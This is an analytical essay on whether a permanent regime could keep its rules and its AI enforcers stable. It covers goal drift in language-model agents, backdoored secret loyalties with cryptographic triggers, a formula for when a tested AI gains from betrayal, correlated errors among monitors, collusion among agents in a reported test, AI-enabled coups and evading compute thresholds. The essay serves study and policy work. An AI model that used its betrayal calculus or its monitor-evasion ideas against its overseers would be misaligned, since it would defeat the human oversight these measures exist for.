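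Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and that AI systems may matter morally too. They think it might be possible to design minds that resets do not harm. A regime founded to protect worthwhile digital lives would have particular reason to find out whether weekly resets harm its AI staff before adopting them.

### Goal drift in today's AI agents

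Researchers have begun to measure drift in language-model agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) examined whether agents departed from their original goal when they met competing goals or after they had pursued another goal as a means to an end. Every agent tested tended to drift more when it had to adapt over a long period under pressure to change course. The report also describes the danger that an agent told to make money for some purpose might come to treat making money as the purpose.

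More recent agents seem to resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximize the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market. Recent agents mostly kept to that goal when the researchers pressed them to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often adopted its behavior instead of returning to the goal.

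That result suggests that resetting an agent may not remove its drift. A fresh agent that takes over a long investigation needs the case notes, and if its predecessor had drifted while writing them, the notes could pass the drift on. Supervisors face a similar trade-off, since reading less of the work they are checking makes them safer from its influence but leaves them knowing less about it.

Notes can also become inaccurate when no agent has changed its aims. Agents with limited memory repeatedly summarize what they know, and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the losses can make the stored version drift from the facts. If each summary kept 99 percent of the important information in the previous one, about 37 percent would remain after a hundred rounds. Error correction would preserve the hundredth summary perfectly, but it wouldn't restore what the earlier rounds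 had lost. A better protection is to keep the original records and compare the agent's memory with them. The paper's framework estimates the gap by turning both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring the distance between them, though the distance may be small even when a crucial word has changed.

These studies tested goals that agents were given in their instructions, and the experiments were very short compared with the time a permanent enforcer would have to operate. They provide little evidence about whether an AGI designed for stability would keep values it had acquired in training. They do show that an agent can resist open pressure to change its goal and still pick up a different one from the material it works with. A regime that relied on passing work from one reset agent to the next would have to prevent this.

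### Changes that follow from sound reasoning

Error correction restores what a system would have computed without a fault, so it does not prevent changes that result from the system computing correctly.

Suppose the rules forbid deleting digital minds, and someone finds an argument that deletion does not harm a mind if a copy survives elsewhere. A hundred copies of the original judge consider the argument on processors that work perfectly, and all find it convincing, so they would approve the change unanimously. Majority voting guards against independent errors, but these judges are all right or all wrong for the same reason. Resetting them wouldn't help either, since each fresh judge would hear the argument and come to agree with it.

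How often this would happen depends partly on how AI systems hold their values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the possibility of a system whose goal is separate from the rest of its thinking, like a file that learning never changes. An institution could then keep the goal fixed mainly by protecting the file. Humans, our only example of general intelligence, seem to hold their values in a mixture of rules of thumb, intuitions and habits of thought. If AGI is similar, new experiences might sometimes change its values. Even with a separate goal file, the system would still have to decide what words in it such as "person" and "weapon" covered.

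The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI values will be separable in this way. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) responds to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument from the book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that living forever does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but people keep changing it, and it "consistently rots".

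Software is a better comparison than firms or nations, because nobody can reset a nation to an earlier state or consult a thousand copies of its founders. An old program usually stops working because the systems around it have changed, even though its own code hasn't. In the same way, a stored AI judge could remain perfectly intact but be unable to give sensible answers about a world it was never designed for.

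Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also raise a possibility that counts against their own claim. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually discover, every institution that takes philosophy seriously might end up behaving in much the same way, whatever its founders wanted. Only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could then keep different values. The three researchers hope few institutions would refuse, but a regime whose rules are meant never to change would have a strong reason to do so.

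But new questions might become rarer over time. A reader commenting on MacAskill's short summary of his essay, *Is there anything we can do*, argues that technological, economic and demographic changes cause much of the change in values and institutions. These changes should all slow once a period of very rapid progress is over, and values should then change more slowly too. If so, a regime's judges would face their hardest cases early, when the regime had the least practice with them.

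### MacAskill's wider case for persistence

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes several ways besides the stored judge in which a society's values might persist. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Future rulers may also be able to design the preferences of the beings they create. A population designed to approve of its government would need no surveillance and wouldn't press for changes to the rules. People who could edit their own minds might make their religious or political convictions unshakeable, perhaps because their community expected it.

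These routes make constant reinterpretation less of a problem, because the people who live under the rules would want to keep them. These routes also leave fewer people able to notice that a rule has gone wrong.

Like *AGI and Lock-in*, MacAskill argues that rulers could build stability in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the first stage lasts ten years and each later stage is twice as long as the one before, so seventeen stages would cover more than a million years. If the rulers had a 95 percent chance of surviving each stage, they would have about a 42 percent chance of surviving all seventeen. At 99 percent per stage, the chance would be about 84 percent.

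He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That would reduce the typical distance from the average by only about 18 percent, leaving most of the uncertainty in place.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the essay and the others in its series, accepts the arguments for persistence but not the claim that anyone can predict whether the lasting effects will be good. Immortal rulers might entrench their prejudices, or they might learn from their mistakes in ways mortal rulers never could. This objection weakens the case for choosing permanent rules now, though it doesn't make them less feasible. Hanson has a related worry about remedies. A central power strong enough to limit competition,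 even to allow careful reflection, might itself freeze values in place. The same worry applies to a regime meant to prevent an evolutionary future.

### How confident the argument's authors are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not give every part of their argument the same weight.

| Claim | Their confidence |
|---|---|
| Institutions could preserve detailed goals without loss | The argument seems solid |
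| A dominant institution could prevent disruption | The argument seems solid |
| AGI systems could adopt the intended goals and keep them | Somewhat less certain |
| An institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to | More likely than not |
| A society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth | Especially confident |
| A society could stay stable for trillions of years, if aliens do not interfere | More likely than not, and at least 20% |

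They think the arguments support the 20 percent figure fairly robustly, but their own best guess is above half. Both figures are estimates of feasibility, not of the chance that a particular regime would survive.

The paper gives no specific, credible objection to complete stability, but it also has no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. A permanent regime needs such a low failure rate that one overlooked source could prevent permanence. If that source changed the regime's rules only once in 200,000 years on average, they would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a million years.

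## Keeping the enforcers loyal

Permanent rules are of little use if the agents enforcing them pursue other goals. People might take control of the agents, their makers might give them the wrong goals, or the enforcement agency might slowly fill with units that are better at growing than at enforcing the rules.

The danger depends on what an enforcer can do:

expected loss = P(it is disloyal) × P(nobody stops it) × damage it can do

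An inspector who takes bribes might let a few hundred unlicensed minds run, and any colleague who read the files could expose the fraud. An AI system that commands the regime's weapons could end the regime, and perhaps nobody else would understand its plans well enough to object. Suppose a regime replaces one enforcer with another that could do ten times the damage, and the chance that nobody stops a disloyal one rises from 1 to 10 percent. The expected loss is then a hundred times greater, so the new enforcer would have to be a hundred times less likely to be disloyal for the risk to stay the same.

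But greater capability can also help whoever monitors the AI systems for disloyalty. If all the regime's AI systems improve together, the chance of catching a disloyal one won't necessarily fall. It falls when one system becomes much more capable than those monitoring it. The damage a disloyal system can do also depends on how much power the regime gives it, so the risk rises fastest for a regime that puts its best AI in sole charge of its weapons.

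### Guardians who guard one another

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards while mocking husbands who had their wives watched. In Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries earlier, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) explains why the question seems to have no answer. If guards need guards, the second set needs a third, and so on, but no society has an infinite supply of guards.

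Hurwicz thinks this is too pessimistic. In his account, enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, for the guards as well as for everyone else. He gives several examples of how a society can manage that with a finite number of guards:

- A device can do the work, like the spikes that slash the tires of drivers who leave a parking lot by the wrong exit.
- Some officials want the rules kept and have enough power or prestige to discourage corruption below them. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they are rare but real.
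- Voters can throw out a supervisor who tolerates corrupt staff.
- Ambition can serve the rules. In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share up the ranks, until senior judicial officials set up a sting that also advanced their own careers.

He also describes three guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. If an honest guard always exposes a corrupt one, the circle fails only when all three are corrupt. If each guard has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, that happens 0.1 percent of the time. If the three are copies of one mind and become corrupt together, it happens 10 percent of the time, the same as with a single guard.

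AI could supply most of what Hurwicz asks for. A chip that blocks unlicensed AIs from running resembles the tire spikes, although someone still controls the chip's design and updates. AI enforcers that really shared the regime's goals would be intervenors, and the regime could make as many as it wanted.

Voters are harder to keep as top-level guardians. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution able to prevent revolutions could still let its population change the system by voting. But in Hurwicz's example, the voters succeed because other officials accept the result and stop obeying the person who lost. If the enforcers are machines that obey only that person, the loser can stay in power despite the vote.

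### Capture by people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey the leader alone. Someone who helps build the systems might give them a secret loyalty, so that they serve the public until that person calls on them. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI good enough at strategy, hacking or weapons design to overpower everyone else.

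The three authors propose countermeasures for each danger. Against open loyalty to one person, they want rules requiring official AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone, including the head of government, take power illegally. For secret loyalties, they propose independent audits of the models and security strict enough to stop insiders from tampering with them. For exclusive access, they propose sharing powerful systems among several bodies and disclosing what the systems can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes a similar approach on a larger scale, with data centers and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries and frontier AI kept available to many parties.

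Secret loyalties are probably the hardest of these to rule out, because a well-chosen trigger could make testing useless. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of factoring a large number. Multiplying two very large primes is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. A builder could therefore keep two such primes secret, put their product in the system, and train the system to obey whoever presented the primes. The system could check the primes instantly, but auditors would have no practical way to find them by testing.

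The paper discusses such inputs in connection with AI systems that misbehave for their own ends, and it suggests two defenses. The institution could supervise a system whenever it met a kind of input that nobody had been able to test. It could also examine the system's internal computations, where a dormant instruction might be visible even if it had never affected behavior. The second defense relies on methods that are still immature, and the first requires a supervisor without the same secret loyalty. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a disloyal generation could pass its loyalty on, and the supervisor might well be descended from the same systems.

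Sharing the best AI systems with outsiders would make a coup harder, but it would also equip a permanent regime's opponents, so the regime may have to keep those systems to itself. It could try to reduce the risk of a coup by dividing them among its own branches, so that no minister or general commanded all of them. It would also need several machines to interpret the rules, because anyone who captured a sole interpreter would control the whole force without touching any other machine.

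*What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Davidson, estimates a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next thirty years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35 percent a year, which is not far below the rate at which ancient empires ended and about 5,000 times too high for a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years. The estimate covers the coming decades, when the technology will be new and most countermeasures missing, so it need not apply to a mature regime. However, the founders would be building the regime during those same decades. A coup then would not necessarily make the regime less durable, because the machinery for keeping rules fixed would preserve the usurper's rules instead.

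### An easier alignment problem

Even if nobody captures the enforcers, they could still have goals that their makers never intended. *AGI and Lock-in* sets a fairly modest standard for avoiding this. An aligned system must be good at achieving the institution's goal, and it may make mistakes, but it must never choose an action because the action would damage the institution. The institution can survive accidents if it keeps copies of everything important, but a clever system deliberately sabotaging it from within is a much more serious threat.

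The paper gives three reasons to expect this problem to be easier than the one AI companies face. First, systems of about human ability would be enough to run a lasting institution, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. Second, a dominant institution could forbid unaligned rivals, so its own systems would not have to match them on cost or speed, and it could spend years studying a single design. Third, the systems' values would only have to be close to the founders'. Founders might reasonably prefer one imperfect handover to AI over an imperfect handover in every generation.

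Time and similar ability also make testing more reliable. An AI system that knows it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. Testers who are at least as capable as the system should be able to spot any flaw that would give the test away, and so can build tests that leave the system unsure. If t is the probability it assigns to being in a test, G what it would gain from a successful betrayal, and L what it would lose if caught, it has reason to betray the institution only when

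(1 − t) × G > t × L

If the institution stages 99 false opportunities for every real one, and the system cannot tell them apart, the chance that any opportunity is a test (t) is 99 percent. Betrayal is then worthwhile only if the gain from success (G) is more than 99 times the loss from being caught (L). A copy due for a reset next week might not lose much from being caught. But capturing one copy would expose the design they all share, so a system that cared about its goals would be risking every copy's chance of achieving them.

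The institution could also question thousands of copies separately, in calm and stressful conditions, while monitoring their internal activity. If a system was caught trying to work out whether it was being tested, that alone would reveal its disloyalty. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that learning what corrupted a system might corrupt the testers too. If even a few testers noticed this and reported it, the institution could reset the whole group.

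The weakest part of this reasoning is the order of events. A regime can ban competitors and take its time on alignment only once it is dominant, and it needs capable AI to become dominant. While it is still racing other countries or companies, it faces the ordinary alignment problem, with pressure to deploy systems before anyone understands them. The paper acknowledges that if AGI spreads before people have solved alignment, they may have no time to solve it afterwards. It says the result would then more likely be control by misaligned AI systems than a return to ordinary human politics.

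Staying at human level might also be impossible. If the minds under regulation became much more capable than the enforcers, the testers' advantage would disappear. The paper suggests, only as a hope, that an institution wanting stronger systems could increase their ability in small steps and have several fast testers check each decision of a slightly more capable system.

Each new enforcer design is another chance for disloyalty to slip through. If careful testing left a 1 percent chance that a design was secretly disloyal, a regime that used one design forever would run that risk once, but a regime that introduced a new design every century would have a 50 percent chance of adopting a disloyal one within about 6,900 years. This gives a regime a reason to stop improving its enforcers, regardless of what the people it is trying to control are doing.

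### Armies of loyal copies

To try to avoid the alignment problem, the regime could staff every office with uploaded copies of its most reliable official, since an upload would have a complete set of human values. *AGI and Lock-in* describes two drawbacks. People care about themselves in particular, so each copy would want its own happiness and the copies could come into conflict. Human values also drift for many unnecessary reasons.

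Shulman had argued earlier, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), that competition would favor copies without the first of these weaknesses. The paper uses "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group could save the state of a member at peak concentration, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman guesses that this might multiply productivity several times for jobs that take less than about an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Uploads that feared deletion would refuse to live like this, and if wages had fallen to the price of computer time, a modest productivity advantage would be enough for superorganisms to price them out.

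Copying would appeal to a government because it could fill the army, the police and the civil service with workers it trusted. It could test one saved copy exhaustively, make billions of copies from it, and replace each after a short period of work, before its loyalties had time to change. Shulman thinks the same methods could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

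However, a superorganism is loyal to its own shared aims, which match the regime's rules only if somebody chose the right mind to copy. A police force made of copies of one mind could turn on the regime without having to recruit anyone. It would also be hard to deter, because it could replace lost members as soon as it had the hardware. Shulman imagines a war in which the winner loses 90 percent of its population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for self-interested individuals, but for a superorganism it would be much like its routine daily deletions.

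Selection could then work inside the agency as it does in a market. Suppose headquarters assigns new copies to the units that report the most violations, and a unit with 1 percent of the staff starts counting doubtful cases as violations. If this makes the unit grow 10 percent a year faster than the others, it will make up half the agency after about 48 years. Half the regime's enforcers will then treat innocent activity as crime, even though no copy has rebelled or suffered a storage error. Headquarters could prevent this by allocating copies according to independent checks of the units' work, or by fixing the size of each unit in advance. Both methods require someone outside the units to decide how much enforcement is enough.

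Hanson doubts that selection would produce loyalty on this scale. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias, 2011), he notes that winning systems in both biology and human organizations often enforce shared values within a body, a team or a firm, but much less within a species or a nation. Here too he doubts that values can be kept separate from the rest of a mind. Parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances may therefore come to value different things, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

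Hanson also argues that brief copies of one central mind would innovate less. Copies that spend years on different jobs acquire different skills, and there may be no way to merge them into a single mind. The mind that is best on average may be worse at every job than a specialist. He adds that most of the gains Shulman describes are available more cheaply through property, contracts and trade. Uploads could even agree to the terms of their lives before anyone created them, including when those lives would end. Hanson accepts that copies of one well-trained worker might dominate an occupation and coordinate a little better as a result, but he sees no reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilization.

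Hanson's objection is stronger against the prediction than against the proposal. A regime with no competitors does not need its police to be as productive as specialists, so it can use loyal generalists that would lose in a market. A reader commented under Hanson's post that copies could disagree about almost everything and still work as a unit, provided each valued the orders of one chain of command above its own life. That point also favors Shulman. But if Hanson is right about the drawbacks of keeping values uniform, a regime that needs expert investigators, engineers and programmers will have to let copies specialize for years and check the loyalty of every one. He may also be right that rival lineages would rarely grow into superorganisms, which would give the regime less to fear from outside.

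### When every watcher makes the same mistake

Even perfectly loyal copies have a collective weakness. Engineers call it common-cause failure, which means that one fault disables every backup at once. Suppose 0.1 percent of situations mislead every copy of a watcher in the same way. In all other situations, each copy independently misses a violation 10 percent of the time. With n copies watching, the chance that all of them miss it is

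P(all miss) = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1ⁿ

One copy of an AI watcher misses about 10 percent of violations, three copies together miss 0.2 percent, and six miss 0.1001 percent. A million copies still miss 0.1 percent, because adding copies removes only the errors they make independently.

With a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a regime that faced one serious attempt a year would have an even chance of one getting through within about 690 years. Adding a second design could greatly reduce the failure rate, but only to the extent that its blind spots differ from the first's. The table assumes that each design has blind spots in 0.1 percent of situations and that enough copies are watching to remove all other errors.

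| Watchers | Chance that all miss an attempt | Years until an even chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 0.1% | 690 |
| Two designs that share half their blind spots | 0.05% | 1,400 |
| Two designs that share 1% of them | 0.001% | 69,000 |
| Two designs with unrelated blind spots | 0.0001% | 690,000 |

Today's language models are closer to the upper rows than their variety of developers might suggest. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers from 71 models on one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and from 349 models on another set of about 12,000. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first set and 42 percent on the second. If they had guessed randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time on the first set and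 13 percent on the second.

Buying from different companies helped only a little. On the first set, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect. By the study's regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74 percent of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Goel and colleagues, who likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is a problem for a regime, which would want its watchers to be both capable and different.

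The study shows how this problem affects a model that judges another model's answers. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Suppose the judge is wrong on half the questions that the other model gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions they both miss, the judge approves 30 percent of the other model's errors, compared with 17 percent if they agreed only by chance. The judges in the study overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own developer. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

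In a simulation of hiring, each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the employers had chosen independently. Shared error does not explain the whole difference, because some employers had drawn the same model and some applicants presumably deserved their low rankings. The result still shows that counting 20 AI systems as 20 separate opinions would be misleading.

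An older comparison, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found even broader agreement. All 37 models failed the same 160 questions on a test of more than 12,000. If each model had failed 70 percent of the questions at random, there would probably have been no question that all of them failed. On one of the 160, every model picked the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test rather than in the models. A regime could have a similar problem, since watchers trained on the same faulty examples would all learn the same errors.

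None of these figures can go straight into the table. They measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option, but a watcher can miss a violation in only one way, by not raising an alarm. A regime would need to know how often one watcher fails when another has failed. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the questions were multiple-choice. The studies are good evidence against assuming that models fail independently, but they don't estimate how far designers could reduce the overlap.

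### Different designs and rival inspectors

Designers could try to diversify the enforcers by having teams that never met train them on different data with different methods. But each additional design might also be disloyal. If three designs each have an independent 1 percent chance of secret disloyalty, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 3 percent. If any one of them could launch the weapons, the regime would be less safe with three designs than with one.

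The risk therefore depends on how the regime combines their decisions. If all three must agree before anyone uses force, a coup requires three disloyal designs, and the chance of that is one in a million. But a single disloyal design can then block enforcement, and the chance of having at least one is 3 percent. If two of the three are enough, it takes two disloyal designs to stage a coup or to block enforcement, and the chance of having at least two is about 0.03 percent. A regime might use different thresholds for different acts, so that one watcher could start an investigation but only a majority could open fire.

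Enforcers with different designs may still have no particular reason to look for each other's faults if they serve the same master, but rivals do have one. Shulman suggests that two distrustful states, each run by its own lineage of copies, could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams with members from both. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code everyone could read, which would protect them from tampering. They would all see the same sensor data, and each could independently warn the outside world. Their other messages would be short and public to prevent hidden codes. Regular resets would stop the inspectors from carrying away the host country's secrets.

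This is close to Hurwicz's circle, but with self-interest in place of an intervenor's honesty. It protects the two lineages from each other but doesn't protect anyone else from them. Two rulers who inspect each other faithfully may still agree to divide the world between them. If their teams grow into a single world authority, as Shulman thinks they could, the rivalry that kept them honest may fade. To preserve that rivalry, a regime would have to give its inspectors lasting reasons to expose one another, such as budgets that depend on the faults they find. But those budgets could also reward inspectors for inventing faults, as with the agency that counted doubtful cases.

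All these calculations also assume that the watchers do not cooperate against the regime. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that many AI agents in a supposedly isolated test had coordinated. A regime that used current systems as watchers therefore could not assume they were independent just because it had tried to keep them apart. Later systems might differ. Designers might learn to build agents that report each other's attempts to collude, but more capable agents might find ways to communicate that their designers had not thought to block.

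## Whether evasion grows with capability

Even if its enforcers stay loyal, a regime has to find people and digital minds that are trying to hide from it, and both sides will improve. A small difference in how fast they improve can decide whether the regime lasts. Suppose a regime has a 0.1 percent chance in its first year of missing something that ends it. If watchers and evaders improve equally fast, that risk stays the same each year, and the regime has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. If evaders improve slightly faster, so that the risk grows by 5 percent a year, it has an even chance of lasting only 73 years. If the risk instead shrinks by 5 percent a year, the regime has a 98 percent chance of lasting forever.

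### The falling cost of a given ability

Time helps evaders mainly by making forbidden projects smaller. Governments that want to track advanced AI often set a threshold in operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. But developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so a model of the same ability needs less computing each year. If the amount falls by a factor g every year, a threshold T that is meant to catch a given ability must fall after t years to

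T / g^t

The table starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations and covers the next five years. It assumes chips that run at 40 percent of capacity and are about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At the start, a 90-day training run at the threshold needs about 32,000 of these chips.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Threshold after five years | Hardware needed by then |
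|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 1.8 × 10^24 | 580 chips for 90 days |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^23 | 130 chips for 90 days |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4 chips for 90 days |
| 10-fold | 10^21 | 1 chip for a month |
| 20-fold | 3 × 10^19 | 1 chip for a day |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many tests on a single scale of ability, then examines three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family used one training recipe, so the differences within it show how much extra computing raises ability. The paper attributes the remaining improvement over time to better methods, and its central estimate is that the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold per year.

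The range around that estimate runs from 1 to 50, largely because results differ across the LLaMA families: the two older ones imply a four- or fivefold fall, and the newest implies a twentyfold one. The threshold would never have to move at the bottom of the range, but at the top it would fall within five years to the amount of computing one chip can do in 13 minutes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI trends, collects estimates whose error ranges span 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

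An evader would usually be repeating something that others had already done, which may be easier than doing it first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how quickly the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls. For each level, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less computing than any earlier model. The computing needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Its forecast for the following year, which takes other evidence into account, is a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

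A commenter on the longer version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable because its results ranged from barely above 1 to above 19,000, depending on the version of the analysis. The commenter also suspected that newer models score well partly because developers tune them to the tests, but agreed that threefold was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

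Catching up is fast partly because developers can train a new model on an older one's output, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the older model's ability while using 3 percent of the computing. A regime that let the public use its best AI would therefore help evaders train their own.

### More places to watch

Smaller projects are harder to find by sampling. In a world with ten million chips, inspectors who want a 95 percent chance of catching a run on 32,000 of them must check about 930 chosen at random. If the same run needs only 130 chips, they must check nearly 230,000, and if it needs only four, they must check more than half the chips in the world.

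The number of possible sites grows as well. Suppose 20 data centers could hold the run today, and the number of possible sites doubles each time the run's size halves. After five years, there would be about 4,900 sites if the run shrinks threefold a year, and 156,000 if it shrinks sixfold. Baker and colleagues propose inspection methods for projects using thousands of chips. A run that needs 32,000 chips now would need fewer than 2,000 in about two and a half years at the threefold rate, or a year and a half at the sixfold rate.

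An evader who already has a copy of a forbidden mind does not have to train one, so the cost of running it matters more. That cost is also falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better software makes open models of a fixed ability 3.2 times cheaper to run each year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. After two years at that rate, the 2,000-chip threshold, which leaves room for 250 hidden minds today, would leave room for about 2,600.

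### Whether a limit on computing would slow the fall

A cap on computing might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most measured gains came from a few innovations that help large training runs much more than small ones. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total gain is more than 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year, the slowest rate in the table. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent progress would have been much smaller without growth in computing.

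That would help the watcher, but the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI notes that abilities kept improving in a recent year when training runs hardly grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that if computing stayed scarce, researchers might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Evaders would benefit most from such algorithms, so the cap might slow research overall but steer it in a direction that helps them.

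For a permanent regime, however, how fast the required computing falls matters less than where it stops falling. It would fall a millionfold in less than 13 years at the threefold annual rate and in six at the tenfold rate. Nobody knows the minimum computing needed to train or run a dangerous mind. If it takes a large data center, the regime can go on watching large data centers, but if a home computer is enough, the regime must control what every computer can run.

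The human brain suggests that the minimum could be low. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 6 × 10^23 in its first 20 years, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. But the brain starts with structure that evolution produced, and engineers might need a great deal of computing to reproduce it.

### How far open models lag in 2026

The AI market gives some idea of how long a leader can stay ahead when there is no global ban. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. Since January 2026, the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. The lag is longer in hacking and computer security. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model matched the score the best closed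 model had reached six or seven months earlier.

The lag varies by model. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

Controls can lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how tighter American rules on renting out chips, together with companies' defenses against distillation, could put Chinese models, many of them open-weight, nine months behind instead of three to six. If the estimate is right, controls by the country with the strongest AI industry would gain it only a few months. A regime could do more by banning the research, but it would need to act before publication, because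 nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have saved. A regime founded in 2035 would have to deal with every open model released before then, on every computer able to run one.

### What a dominant watcher can do

*AGI and Lock-in* predicts that the watcher will win if it is already a dominant institution. Workers can hurt an ordinary state by refusing to work, and officials can hurt it by refusing to carry out orders. But if loyal AI systems ran the power plants, the factories and the army, the paper argues, opponents could do serious damage only by taking some harmful action, which watchers could look for. The institution could also run far more loyal AI systems than there were people or disloyal AI systems, ban any AI more capable than its own, and learn from each attempt it noticed.

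Having many watchers helps most with work they can divide, such as checking 156,000 sites. It helps less against a plan none of them understands, so the paper concedes that the watchers must stay at the frontier of AI.

Each time the regime adopts a new enforcer design, it risks introducing one that is secretly disloyal, so it has a reason to stop changing its enforcers. It can stop safely only while its ban on better AI holds. If better AI becomes cheap enough to train in hiding, the regime must either keep upgrading its enforcers and accept that risk, or leave them as they are and let evaders overtake them.

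A large lead in AI capability may also be of limited use. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that when a field approaches the best performance possible, the leader's advantage shrinks and may disappear. Even a large lead may not help if defense is harder than attack. For example, a very good protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one study suggests that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

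Learning from failures is also limited, because a regime can't learn from an evasion it never notices. Suppose evaders are spread evenly over ten methods and the regime reliably detects nine of those methods, so it stops 90 percent of evaders. If those who escape then recruit others to the tenth method, the regime's success rate falls toward zero, even though nobody has invented a new method. The regime can look for such gaps by having its own agents try to evade it, but they can test only the methods they can think of.

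The paper also concedes that cybersecurity is its main uncertainty. The number of watchers is a less useful guide here, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has overlooked. More capable AI would help both of them search for flaws.

### When more effort on both sides favors the watcher

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. Suppose a computer system has N hidden flaws, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average. The attacker spends A, the defender spends D, and they find flaws independently. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. While neither side's effort exceeds N, the number of flaws the attacker can expect to find and still use is

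A × (N − D) / N

Once D reaches N, the defender has found everything and the attacker has nothing left to use. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
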